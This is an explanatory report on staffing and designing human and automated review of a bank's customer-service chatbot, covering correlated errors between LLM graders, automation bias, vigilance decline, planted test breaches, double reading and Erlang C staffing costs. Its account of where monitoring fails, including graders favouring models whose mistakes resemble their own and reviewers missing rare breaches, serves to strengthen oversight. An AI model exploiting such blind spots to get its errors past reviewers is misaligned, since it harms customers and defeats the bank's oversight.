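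Using a different company's model helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When one model's answers were used to grade the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company.

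*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, and that graders favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. Testing each grader separately doesn't solve this. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, requires graders to pass tests of general ability, task knowledge and consistency, but notes that graders that pass can still fail in the same way.

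This limits how many more breaches a bank can catch by adding a second grader. Suppose two graders each miss 20% of breaches, and the bank flags a conversation if either grader marks it as a breach. If their mistakes were independent, they would both miss only 4%, or eight of the example bank's 200 serious breaches a month. If they always missed the same ones, the bank would still miss 40. The real figure is probably in between, and the bank can measure it by running both graders on the same expert-labelled breaches.

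When a rule requires a calculation, ordinary code is a better check than another language model. Code can count the days since a customer signed a loan agreement or add up the refunds the chatbot has promised, and it won't repeat the chatbot's error unless a programmer has made the same one. For rules about wording and judgment, the bank still needs people to read unflagged conversations, preferably without seeing the grader's result first.

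## How well reviewers catch mistakes

The example bank's grader flags 160 of the month's 200 serious breaches, but reviewers still have to recognise them when they read the conversations. If they spot 85% of the 160, they catch 136 and clear the other 24 as harmless, so the bank finds 68% of all 200 breaches.

The 85% figure is an assumption and may be too high. Little research has tested people on bank transcripts, so the best evidence comes from studies of doctors who use AI and of people doing search tasks in laboratories. In these studies, people tend to accept a machine's output, lose attention over time, and miss things they rarely see.

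### Accepting what the machine says

Automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's output, leads to two kinds of error, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI software that looks for security flaws. In an error of commission, a person follows incorrect advice, such as when a reviewer approves the chatbot's false claim that card payments abroad are free. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the machine did not flag. For example, a reviewer might check the refund promise that the grader flagged but overlook an unregistered dispute in the same conversation.

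Training does not remove the bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the doctors. These doctors scored 73.3% for their reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others.

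According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. But no group worked without AI, so part of the gap may exist because correct advice helped the other doctors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, cites a study of 223 healthcare professionals that did measure accuracy without AI. Incorrect AI advice pushed their accuracy well below that baseline.

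Experience helps reviewers catch mistakes somewhat. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than correct, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

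The AI in these experiments was wrong far more often than the example bank's chatbot. A bank's reviewers therefore have more reason to trust the chatbot, which could make them less careful.

Reviewers may also check the wrong things. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 36 people overseeing an AI agent that wrote software. The participants felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. A bank reviewer would make the same mistake by confirming that a reply is polite and plausible without checking it against the fee schedule.

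False alarms can lead people to ignore a machine's warnings. Most flags at the example bank lead to nothing serious, so reviewers may start to dismiss them after a quick glance.

### Losing attention over a long watch

In the 1940s, the British air force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in regular steps, and press a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour of a two-hour watch, and about a quarter or more in each later half hour.

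Live supervision is the form of review most like Mackworth's task, because the reviewer has to wait for something to go wrong. A person reading finished transcripts sets their own pace and can take a break without missing anything, so their attention may decline less.

However, reading transcripts can be dull too. A reviewer at the example bank who reads 2,400 transcripts over 21 working days reads about 114 a day. About six of those contain a serious breach if the conversations were flagged, compared with one every four or five days if they are a random sample of all conversations.

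In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, and measured how often their minds wandered. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If the same is true of transcripts, some reviewers miss breaches of rules they know because their minds have wandered.

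Reviewers may also choose to check less. The people interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, checked more or less depending on the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. Under time pressure, they put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had produced its output. Some kept clicking and responding without thinking about the content, so a log of a reviewer's activity is poor evidence of attention.

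Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI gradually erodes the skills that oversight requires. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", in which people lose skill as machines take over routine work and are then least prepared when they have to step in. A reviewer who has not handled a disputed payment in two years might no longer notice that the chatbot has left out a step. The argument is plausible, but much of its evidence concerns people who use AI for their own work rather than full-time reviewers.

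### Missing what is rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the original experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of displays with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and separated two possible reasons why people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. People may become less able to tell a target from everything else (lower sensitivity), or they may want more evidence before answering "present" (a stricter criterion). Rarity had no clear effect on sensitivity but shifted the criterion towards "absent" by an average of 1.8 standard deviations.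 Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average may be too high. Professional searchers, such as radiologists and airport screeners, did not differ reliably from novices.

This suggests that more training in the rules won't be enough. A reviewer may recognise a doubtful promise but decide it is probably fine because the previous hundred transcripts were fine.

The experiments used images, so it's uncertain how well the results apply to text. A scoring sheet might help, since reviewers have to answer each question instead of just looking for something wrong. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) summarises research in which the low-prevalence effect disappeared when people were asked to pick the item that most resembled the target, then returned when they had to decide whether that item was really a target. A scoring sheet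 may similarly direct a reviewer to the right sentence without making them more willing to call it a breach.

The effect matters most for the random sample that the bank uses to estimate how many breaches its grader misses. At the example bank, only about one unflagged conversation in 2,400 contains a serious breach, which is rarer than in nearly all the experiments. If reviewers recognise only a share *s* of the breaches they read, the rule of three for a sample with no breaches found becomes

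*p* ≈ 3 / (*s* × *n*)

With a sample of 2,000 and reviewers who catch every breach in it, the upper limit was about 145 missed breaches a month. If reviewers catch 70% of the breaches in the sample, the limit rises to about 210.

### Doubts among bankers and regulators

Bankers have started to worry about inattentive reviewers. In June 2026, American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reported a survey of 230 US bank professionals by Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells compliance software. When asked which human factor most threatened their AI safety framework, 34% chose automation bias and 27% chose misaligned incentives, the two most common answers. Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer linked the two, saying that employees rewarded for speed will probably defer to the AI. The survey did not measure how often reviewers miss mistakes.

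Some regulators doubt that checking individual outputs is the right control. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consider overall accountability more important. They think a firm should make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as it would for a process without AI. Three months earlier, firms had told the Bank of England that the human-in-the-loop model was breaking down as they used more AI, according to *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026).

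Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) reports that the European Banking Authority, which writes rules for EU banks, has been meeting national authorities to make sure bankers adequately oversee the processes AI handles.

An executive who is accountable for a chatbot needs people to read some of its conversations, because software can't reliably find every kind of breach. The executive also needs to know what share of breaches the reviewers catch, and should be able to change the chatbot, the grader or the workload if that share is too low. Accountability may also make reviewers more careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface.

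### What reviewers can do under good conditions

People can catch many of a language model's mistakes. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists judged that 6.5% of the responses from AMIE, Google's medical AI, contained clinically significant hallucinations. The cardiologists overseeing the model caught most of these, and combining their work with the model's led to fewer errors overall. They could also question the model, which corrected itself when asked about a hallucination.

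*For the record* (2026), a review of software that writes medical notes from speech, cites an even larger benefit from human review, which reduced clinically significant errors in notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were so common in these notes that reviewers had reason to expect them, so the result is weak evidence of how well reviewers catch rare breaches. The paper adds that omissions may be especially hard to notice.

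A bank can give its reviewers some of the same advantages. They need enough time to check a claim, the authority to hold a reply or reverse an action, and the relevant records on the same screen. According to *Trusting the Tool*, an AI's explanations can make people rely on it too much, but explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. The grader should therefore link the chatbot's "no fee" to the 3% entry in the fee schedule instead of writing a paragraph to support its verdict.

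The queue also has to be short enough for reviewers to use that time. The 3,154 flagged conversations take about 158 hours to read at three minutes each. If the bank gives them all to one reviewer with 120 hours a month, that person has to average about 2 minutes 17 seconds per conversation or leave some unread.

Spending more time on review is not always worthwhile. Patrick Hall of George Washington University gave American Banker the example of an AI agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. Hall said it would be quicker in that case to do the work by hand.

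### Planted test breaches

Airports already test baggage screeners by using software to insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. The software notifies screeners when they have spotted an inserted image and records their results. Screeners who do badly over a month must take remedial training.

Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In one experiment, 32 students searched displays of 24 letters and similar shapes for a T or an O, both of which were rare. In one block, the researchers added displays that always contained a target and showed the students where it was after they answered. The students found 75.6% of the real targets in this block, compared with 68.0% in a block without planted targets, and false alarms did not clearly increase.

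The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. In another experiment, with 160 students, those who saw planted targets of only one kind got better at finding that kind but not the other. A bank that plants only false refund promises should therefore not expect reviewers to notice more missed disputes. It should plant every important kind of breach, especially omissions, and include cases in every language its customers use.

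Caruso and colleagues found that the low-prevalence effect was stronger in experiments that gave feedback after every item, probably because most of the feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. The bank should tell reviewers how they did on planted breaches, but not tell them each time they correctly pass a clean transcript.

If the example bank adds 100 planted breaches to the month's flagged conversations, reading them takes five hours and raises the share of conversations with a serious breach from 5.1% to 8.0%. If reviewers catch 85 of the 100, their true catch rate for breaches like these is probably between 77% and 91%. The bank can create the planted cases by changing the names and amounts in past breaches. It must leave these cases out of its breach statistics. Under pre-send approval, the software must stop a planted draft from being sent even if the reviewer approves it.

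Planted tests may still overstate how well reviewers catch mistakes, because the bank can only plant breaches it has thought of. They are also not clearly better than the alternatives. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people screen each image.

### A second independent reader

If a second reviewer also spots 85% of breaches, and their mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewer's, they will find about 20 of the 24 breaches the first missed. Together they catch 156 of the 160 flagged breaches, or 78% of all 200.

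In practice, readers tend to miss the same breaches, because some are harder to spot than others. Suppose 120 of the 160 flagged breaches are obvious and each reader catches 99% of them, while the other 40 are subtle and each reader catches 43%. Each reader still catches 136 on average. But two readers both miss a given subtle breach about 32% of the time (0.57 × 0.57), so together they miss about 13 breaches and catch 147.

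In general, if two readers are equally skilled and work separately, the chance that both miss a breach is

*m*² + *v*

Here *m* is the average chance that one reader misses a breach, and *v* is the variance of that chance across breaches. If all breaches were equally hard to catch, *v* would be zero and 2.25% of them (0.15²) would get past both readers. In the example, *v* is about 0.059, so 8.1% get past both.

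| Readers | Flagged breaches caught | Share of all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 136 | 68% |
| Two readers who miss the same breaches | 136 | 68% |
| Two readers, with 40 subtle breaches | 147 | 73.5% |
| Two readers with independent errors | 156 | 78% |

Even 147 may be an optimistic figure. The two reviewers have probably had the same training and use the same scoring sheet, so they may misread a rule in the same way. If both see the grader's explanation first, it can mislead them both. At a minimum, the second reviewer should not know what the first decided.

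Experiments on double reading, in which two people check the same material separately, have had mixed results. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which it reduced the low-prevalence effect (the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare) and another in which it did not. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, two people who searched together did not find more rare targets. Unlike separate readers, though, partners can influence each other.

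Rereading all the flagged conversations would take another 158 hours a month. In the example with subtle breaches, this would catch 11 more breaches, at about 14 hours each. Lowering the grader's threshold from medium to low would be about as efficient. It would flag another 5,010 transcripts containing 20 breaches, and a single reader would catch 17 of those breaches, at about 15 hours each. Double reading is a better use of time when limited to a smaller group of conversations, such as those the first reviewer marked as doubtful.

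The bank can also underestimate the number of breaches if it relies on the overlap between two readers. Each reader catches 136 and they share 125, so a standard estimate that assumes the readers catch breaches independently gives 136 × 136 / 125, or about 148. The real number is 160. The estimate is too low because it leaves out most of the subtle breaches that neither reader notices.

### Judging before seeing the AI's verdict

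Psychologists have found that people rely less on AI if they have to make their own decision before seeing its recommendation. At the example bank, a reviewer could complete the scoring sheet before seeing the grader's verdict. If the two differed, the reviewer would look again and record why they kept or changed their answer.

Hiding the verdict isn't enough if reviewers know that every conversation in the queue was flagged. The bank could mix the 3,154 flagged conversations with its random sample of 2,000 unflagged ones and hide which is which. This would lower the share with a serious breach from 5.1% to 3.1%, which may strengthen the low-prevalence effect. Adding 100 planted breaches would bring the share back to about 5%.

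When reviewers approve replies before they are sent, it is harder to have them find the answer independently first, because their task is to judge a draft. For a factual question, the screen can show the customer's message and the bank's records first, then reveal the draft once the reviewer has noted the correct figure. The customer waits longer, so this suits a large payment better than an ordinary fee question.

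Another approach is to give reviewers more information about the AI's reliability. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors, all with AI training, assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on scores from three different models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the true benefit could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

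The trial tested both additions together, so it can't show which one helped. A traffic light could also do harm when the models miss the same mistake, because a green light on a bad reply would give the reviewer another reason to approve it.

### Rotation and shorter shifts

Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted by American Banker, recommends rotating AI reviews among teams, naming a weekly "AI skeptic" to look for missed errors, and sometimes bringing in outside reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotation, along with training people to recognise fatigue. These proposals are sensible, but neither source reports an experiment testing them on people reading chatbot conversations. A reviewer new to the work may notice what others have learned to ignore, but may also know the rules less well.

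Shorter shifts have a clearer basis in Mackworth's results, at least for live supervision. A bank could have reviewers watch conversations for 30 minutes and then spend 30 minutes on other work. People reading finished transcripts can probably review for longer at a stretch, but there is no good basis for a precise limit.

Forcing reviewers to slow down is less promising. In search experiments, making people wait before answering did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect. A bank that disables the "approve" button for 20 seconds can't assume that the reviewer will use that time to read.

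The bank can use planted breaches to set its own limits. If it spreads 100 a month evenly over six hours of the working day, each hour gets about 17, so one month's results would reveal only a very large drop in the catch rate. After six months, each hour would have about 100, enough to detect a fall from 85% in the first hour to 65% in the last.

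## How many reviewers are needed and what they cost

A bank can estimate how many reviewers it needs with one formula:

reviewers = items × minutes per item / (60 × productive hours per reviewer)

An item can be a transcript, a draft reply or a conversation in progress. Productive hours are the paid hours left for review after holidays, sickness, training, meetings and breaks. A full-time US job has about 173 paid hours a month, so the example bank's figure of 120 productive hours allows 31% of paid time for these other activities. Call centres make the same adjustment. *Telephone Call Centers* (Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, 2003) describes how planners calculate the number of people the schedule requires, then raise it to cover breaks, meetings, training and absence.

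### The price of each arrangement

To read every transcript, the example bank needs (100,000 × 3) / (60 × 120) = 41.7 reviewers, or 42 people at $6,000 a month each. The table shows the same calculation for the other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Hours a month | Reviewers | Cost a month | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read every transcript afterwards | 5,000 | 42 | $252,000 | $2.52 |
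| Watch every conversation live, three at a time | 4,444 | 37 | $222,000 | $2.22 |
| Approve every reply, at 20 seconds each | 3,889 | 33 | $198,000 | $1.98 |
| Read 3,154 flagged and 2,000 randomly sampled transcripts | 258 | 3 | $18,000 | $0.18 |

In the table, approval takes fewer hours than reading afterwards only because it is timed at 20 seconds a reply, which assumes that the reviewer has followed the conversation and doesn't need to reread it. At 26 seconds a reply, the time implied by spending three minutes on a transcript, both methods take 5,000 hours. The figures for approval and live watching are also too low because they include no spare staff for busy periods.

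Reading every transcript costs 14 times as much as reading only the flagged and sampled ones, but catches only about a quarter more serious breaches. If reviewers spot 85% of the serious breaches they read, they catch 170 a month by reading everything and about 137 by reading the selection. The bank would pay an extra $234,000 a month to catch 33 more breaches, or about $7,000 each. This estimate is optimistic, because people miss more breaches when nearly every transcript is clean. The bank would usually do better to spend the money on preventing breaches or on a better grader.

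The bank needs more than three reviewers to read everything it has decided to read. Suppose Tier 2, whose conversations a person reads by the next business day, contains another 8,000 transcripts that the grader did not flag. Reading them takes 400 hours. If 2% of all conversations reach Tier 1 and each needs one approval, that adds 100 hours. This brings the total to 758 hours, which requires seven reviewers and costs $42,000 a month, or $0.42 a conversation.

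### Why live work needs spare staff

A customer whom the chatbot has just passed to a person can't wait until tomorrow, as a transcript can. Suppose the example bank has 350 conversations in its peak hour and passes 6% of them to a person, and each escalation takes 8 minutes. Those 21 escalations create 168 minutes of work in that hour, which is a load of 2.8 (168 ÷ 60).

Three people on duty are enough by the workload formula, but they would be busy 93% of the time. Escalations arrive at uneven intervals, and some take longer than others. If four customers need help at once, one has to wait, and with so little spare time the team may take hours to catch up.

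Call centres commonly estimate these waits with the Erlang C formula. For a load *R* and *N* people on duty, the calculation has three steps:

*A* = 1 + *R* + *R*<sup>2</sup>/2! + … + *R*<sup>*N*−1</sup>/(*N* − 1)!

*B* = (*R*<sup>*N*</sup>/*N*!) × *N*/(*N* − *R*)

share of customers who wait = *B* / (*A* + *B*)

The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. With four people and a load of 2.8, *A* is 11.38 and *B* is 8.54, so 8.54 / 19.92, or 43%, of customers have to wait. The average wait over all customers, including those who get help immediately, is

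average wait = share who wait × handling time / (*N* − *R*)

which here is 0.43 × 8 / 1.2, or 2.9 minutes.

| People on duty | Share of time busy | Customers who wait | Average wait | Customers who wait over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93% | 88% | 35 minutes | 60% |
| 4 | 70% | 43% | 2.9 minutes | 4.5% |
| 5 | 56% | 19% | 41 seconds | 0.3% |
| 6 | 47% | 8% | 11 seconds | Under 0.1% |

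Adding the fourth person makes by far the largest difference. Four may be enough for a bank that mainly wants to meet California's 15-minute standard. But 43% of customers would still have to wait, for an average of 6.7 minutes, and a customer in the middle of a scam could lose their savings in that time. Adding a fifth person helps, as does moving urgent cases to the front of the queue. The formula doesn't account for moving urgent cases forward because it assumes that staff help customers in the order they arrive.

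The formula also assumes that customers arrive at random at a steady average rate, that handling times follow a particular random pattern, and that nobody gives up waiting, although real customers do. Robbins, Medeiros and Harrison (2010), in *Does the Erlang C model fit in real call centers?*, compared the formula with a more realistic simulation and found that it makes large errors, mostly by predicting worse service than customers would get. The errors were strongly related to how many callers hung up. For a bank, this better-than-predicted service is not very reassuring, because a customer who hangs up shortens the queue for everyone else but may still have a disputed payment that nobody has registered.

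A small increase in handling time can undo most of the benefit of an extra reviewer. If reviewers spend two more minutes writing up each case, the load rises from 2.8 to 3.5. With five reviewers, 38% of customers then have to wait and the average wait is 2.5 minutes, which is nearly as bad as with four reviewers under the original assumptions.

The bank also has to staff the rest of the day. Suppose the chatbot is open 12 hours a day, seven days a week, with 21 escalations an hour in the four busiest hours and 14.5 an hour in the others. If the bank keeps five people on duty at busy times and four otherwise, it needs 1,560 hours of staffing a month, or 13 people. The month's 6,000 escalations take only 800 hours to handle, less than seven people's time. Each takeover therefore costs $13, about twice the $6.67 the bank pays for eight minutes of a reviewer's time.

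Only part of this cost comes from supervising the chatbot. Many of these customers would have called or written to the bank anyway, and an employee would have had to help them. A bank that includes all 13 people in its review budget therefore overstates the cost of review.

The takeover team is also idle for about 760 hours a month, almost exactly the time the bank's other review takes. The same people could in principle do both jobs, but the idle time comes in short stretches, and a reviewer who has to leave a transcript halfway through may lose track of it. If the team used half its idle time for reading, the bank would need about three fewer reviewers.

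Larger teams need proportionally less spare capacity. If escalations double to 42 an hour and staff double to eight people, the share of customers who wait falls from 43% to 27%, and the average wait falls from 2.9 minutes to 0.9 minutes. Each person is as busy as before, but all eight are less likely to be occupied at once than all four were.

Pre-send approval benefits from this effect because it involves many small tasks. In the peak hour, the chatbot drafts 2,450 replies, which at 20 seconds each would keep 13.6 reviewers fully busy. A draft would wait about 45 seconds to be opened with 14 reviewers on duty, but less than four seconds with 16. The bank would need about 40 reviewers in total instead of 33 to keep delays that short all day. This is still a rough estimate because it assumes that any reviewer can approve any draft without first reading the earlier messages.

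### How many conversations one person can watch

The estimate of 37 reviewers for live supervision depends on each of them watching three conversations at once. Researchers who study how people supervise robots have a formula for this limit. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), call the number of robots that one person can operate the fan-out:

fan-out = activity time / interaction time

Activity time is how long a robot can work before it needs attention. Interaction time is how long the person then spends on it, including time spent working out what is going on. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in Olsen and Wood's simulated search tasks, the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight per person. Olsen and Wood expected that number to depend heavily on the task.

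*FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone supervision, used the formula to decide how many drones to give each pilot. It found that a drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Restarting one after charging took the pilot about 5 seconds, taking manual control 38 seconds, and replanning its route 51 seconds. These figures imply a fan-out of roughly nine to twelve drones per pilot.

A reviewer has to attend to a chatbot much more often if they must check everything it writes. The chatbot replies about every 69 seconds, and each reply takes 20 to 26 seconds to read and check. This gives a fan-out (the number of conversations one reviewer can handle at once) of 2.7 to 3.4, so a careful reviewer could manage about three at most.

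The number is similar for Alibaba's customer service staff. In the trial of live supervision, Wang and colleagues found that workers had an average of 3.14 chats open at once. But people handled more than 94% of these chats themselves, so the figure mostly measures how many customers a person can serve, not how many chatbots a person can watch. Typing replies takes longer than reading them, which suggests that a reviewer could watch more than three chats. But Alibaba's workers could leave one customer waiting while they dealt with another, whereas a chatbot keeps replying even when nobody is watching.

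Other data from the trial suggest that three chats at once may be an overestimate. Workers spent an average of 248 seconds in each chat's window and 213 seconds away from it. If a worker can look at only one window at a time, these times allow for fewer than two simultaneous chats on average. Wang and colleagues counted open chats whenever a new one started, which may have overrepresented busy periods. They also cite earlier research in which multitasking let workers serve more customers but slowed their replies and lowered service quality.

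The number of conversations each reviewer watches at once has a large effect on cost. The bank needs 56 reviewers if each watches two, but 28 if each watches four. An average of 47 conversations run at once in the peak hour, so 16 reviewers could watch them all at three each. But about two-fifths of the time there would be more than 48 conversations, which is the most 16 reviewers could watch. The bank would need 20 reviewers on duty to keep conversations from exceeding the reviewers' capacity more than 5% of the time.

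A reviewer who responds only to alerts can cover far more. If software raises an alert in one conversation out of 20, and each alert takes three minutes to check, the reviewer covers 160 minutes of conversation with three minutes of work, a fan-out of 53. However, the reviewer isn't really watching 53 conversations, and will almost certainly miss any breach the software misses.

### What reviewers earn

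The $6,000 monthly cost per reviewer is an assumption, but official US pay data can replace it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives* gives median pay of $44,770 a year ($21.53 an hour) in May 2025, and slightly more at insurers. The bureau's *Compliance Officers* gives $82,310 for those in finance and insurance.

Employers also pay for benefits, which make up 31.5% of the cost of a full-time private-sector worker, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). That figure includes paid leave (8.1% of the total cost), which an annual salary already covers, so salary is about 76.6% of the full cost. The estimates below are therefore salaries divided by 0.766.

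| Reviewer | Pay and benefits a month | Read everything (42 reviewers) | Read flagged and sampled (3 reviewers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representative | $4,870 | $2.05 a conversation | $0.15 a conversation |
| Example bank's assumption | $6,000 | $2.52 | $0.18 |
| Compliance officer in finance or insurance | $8,950 | $3.76 | $0.27 |

The assumed $6,000 is therefore reasonable for service staff, leaving about $1,130 for managers, software and equipment, but it is much too low for compliance officers. Most banks would probably want service staff to do most of the reading and pass doubtful cases to a compliance officer. Six service representatives and one compliance officer would cost about $38,200 a month in pay and benefits.

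These figures leave out some costs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) explains that the wage survey behind them excludes overtime and extra pay for particular shifts, so a team that supervises a chatbot at night will cost more. Training is also expensive. Most service representatives need two to four weeks of it, but those in finance and insurance may need several months to learn the regulations, and some need a state licence.

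Staff turnover adds to the cost. Gans and colleagues reported in 2003 that many call centres lost more than half their employees each year. If half of a bank's reviewers left each year and each replacement trained for three months, the bank would on average be paying for trainees equal in number to an eighth of its review team. The turnover figure is old and comes from telephone work, so a bank should use its own.

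### Which assumption matters most

Cost depends most on how many transcripts people read, since reading all of them takes 19 times as many hours as reading only the flagged and sampled ones. If the bank reads only a selection, cost depends most on the grader's false-positive rate.

The table changes one assumption at a time from a baseline of 258 hours of review a month, which cost $12,900. Review costs $50 an hour unless the changed assumption alters that rate, and fractions of a reviewer are not rounded up.

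| Assumption | Range tested | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Productive hours per reviewer | 140 to 100 | $11,000 to $15,500 |
| Full cost per reviewer | $4,870 to $8,950 | $10,500 to $19,200 |
| Minutes per transcript | 2 to 5 | $8,600 to $21,500 |
| False-positive rate, with recall fixed at 80% | 1% to 15% | $7,900 to $42,800 |

A false-positive rate of 15% is plausible, since Yu and colleagues' grader had about that rate in a small test. A bank could therefore save more by measuring and improving its grader than by negotiating over reviewers' wages. Cutting the reading time per transcript from three minutes to two would in theory reduce the cost by a third, but reviewers who hurry may miss breaches.

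### What firms say they have saved

Whether review is worth the cost depends partly on how much the chatbot saves. At the CFPB's estimate of about $0.70 saved per interaction, the example bank's chatbot would save $70,000 a month. Seven reviewers would cost $42,000 a month, or 60% of that saving, and reading every transcript would cost more than three times the saving. However, the estimate predates most banks' use of language models, and firms have since reported much larger savings.

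In 2024 Sebastian Siemiatkowski, chief executive of Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, told shareholders that its AI assistant did the work of 700 employees. Finextra's *Klarna takes foot off AI gas as CEO acknowledges importance of human* reports that the workforce had shrunk from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year as people left, and that Siemiatkowski hoped to reduce it to 2,000.

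In May 2025 Klarna began hiring people for customer service again. Siemiatkowski said customers should always be able to reach a person, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. The company was testing a system that let employees log in and work remotely, much as Uber drivers do, and hoped these employees would eventually replace its few thousand outsourced agents. So Klarna was partly changing who did the human work, and the hiring doesn't show that it had given up on the chatbot.

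After Klarna's third-quarter results in 2025, the trade publication CX Dive reported that the company's AI assistant was doing the work of 853 employees and had saved $60 million. Klarna said the assistant handled two-thirds of all inquiries and had reduced repeat problems by 25%. CX Dive reported that the company still spent $50 million on customer service and operations.

The claimed $60 million saving works out at about $70,000 for each of the 853 employees. It looks more like an estimate of the hiring Klarna avoided than a measured fall in its spending. That is a reasonable way to count savings at a growing company, and Klarna had 114 million active users by then, 32% more than a year earlier, but it is harder to check. Neither the $60 million nor the $50 million shows how much Klarna spends on checking the chatbot's answers.

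In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot that sorts incoming calls. It withdrew the plan in August, apologised, and let the employees stay, move to other jobs or leave. The bank told Information Age that it had been wrong to decide the jobs were no longer needed (*CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*).

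Commonwealth Bank said its bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. The employees' union disputed this in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Now that's an embarassing U-turn*, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones.

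The plan looks doubtful under the workload formula even if the bank's figure was right. At 8 minutes each, 2,000 calls take 267 hours a week. An employee with 120 productive hours a month has about 28 a week, so the bot would have replaced fewer than ten people. The average call would have to last about 37 minutes to justify 45 job cuts. The bank may have had other reasons for the cuts, or its employees may do more than answer calls. Still, anyone proposing such a plan should do this calculation first.

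The bank kept cutting jobs after the reversal. *Australia's Biggest Bank to Cut 120 More Jobs Amid AI Push* (Henderson, 2026) reports about 300 cuts, followed by about 120 more. Automation directly affected only six of the 43 jobs cut at Bankwest, one of the bank's subsidiaries. A headline about cuts during an "AI push" is therefore weak evidence of how much work AI has taken over.

### Forecasts of the cost per resolved query

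Chatbots may also become more expensive. The research firm Gartner (2026) forecast that generative AI would cost more than $3 per resolved customer query by 2030, which is more than many offshore human agents cost. It expects data centres to cost more, AI vendors to end the subsidised prices they have used to grow, and chatbots to take on harder tasks that need more computing and more expensive staff. This forecast is uncertain because the price of a given level of AI ability could keep falling.

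If Gartner is right and the chatbot resolves every conversation, seven reviewers would add $0.42, or 14%, to a $3 query. In practice, the chatbot will resolve fewer. If it resolves only half, review will cost $0.84 per resolved query, and the bank must also pay people to finish the rest. An 8-minute conversation with an employee of the example bank costs $6.67, so a supervised chatbot would still be cheaper than the bank's own staff. It would save nothing compared with an offshore agent who costs less than $3, unless that agent's conversations needed just as much review.

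Gartner also expects AI regulation to increase the volume of customer service involving a person by 30% by 2028. At the example bank, 30% more escalations would raise the peak load from 2.8 to 3.64. With five people on duty, 42% of customers would then have to wait, and the average wait across all customers would be 2.5 minutes, so the bank would need a sixth person.

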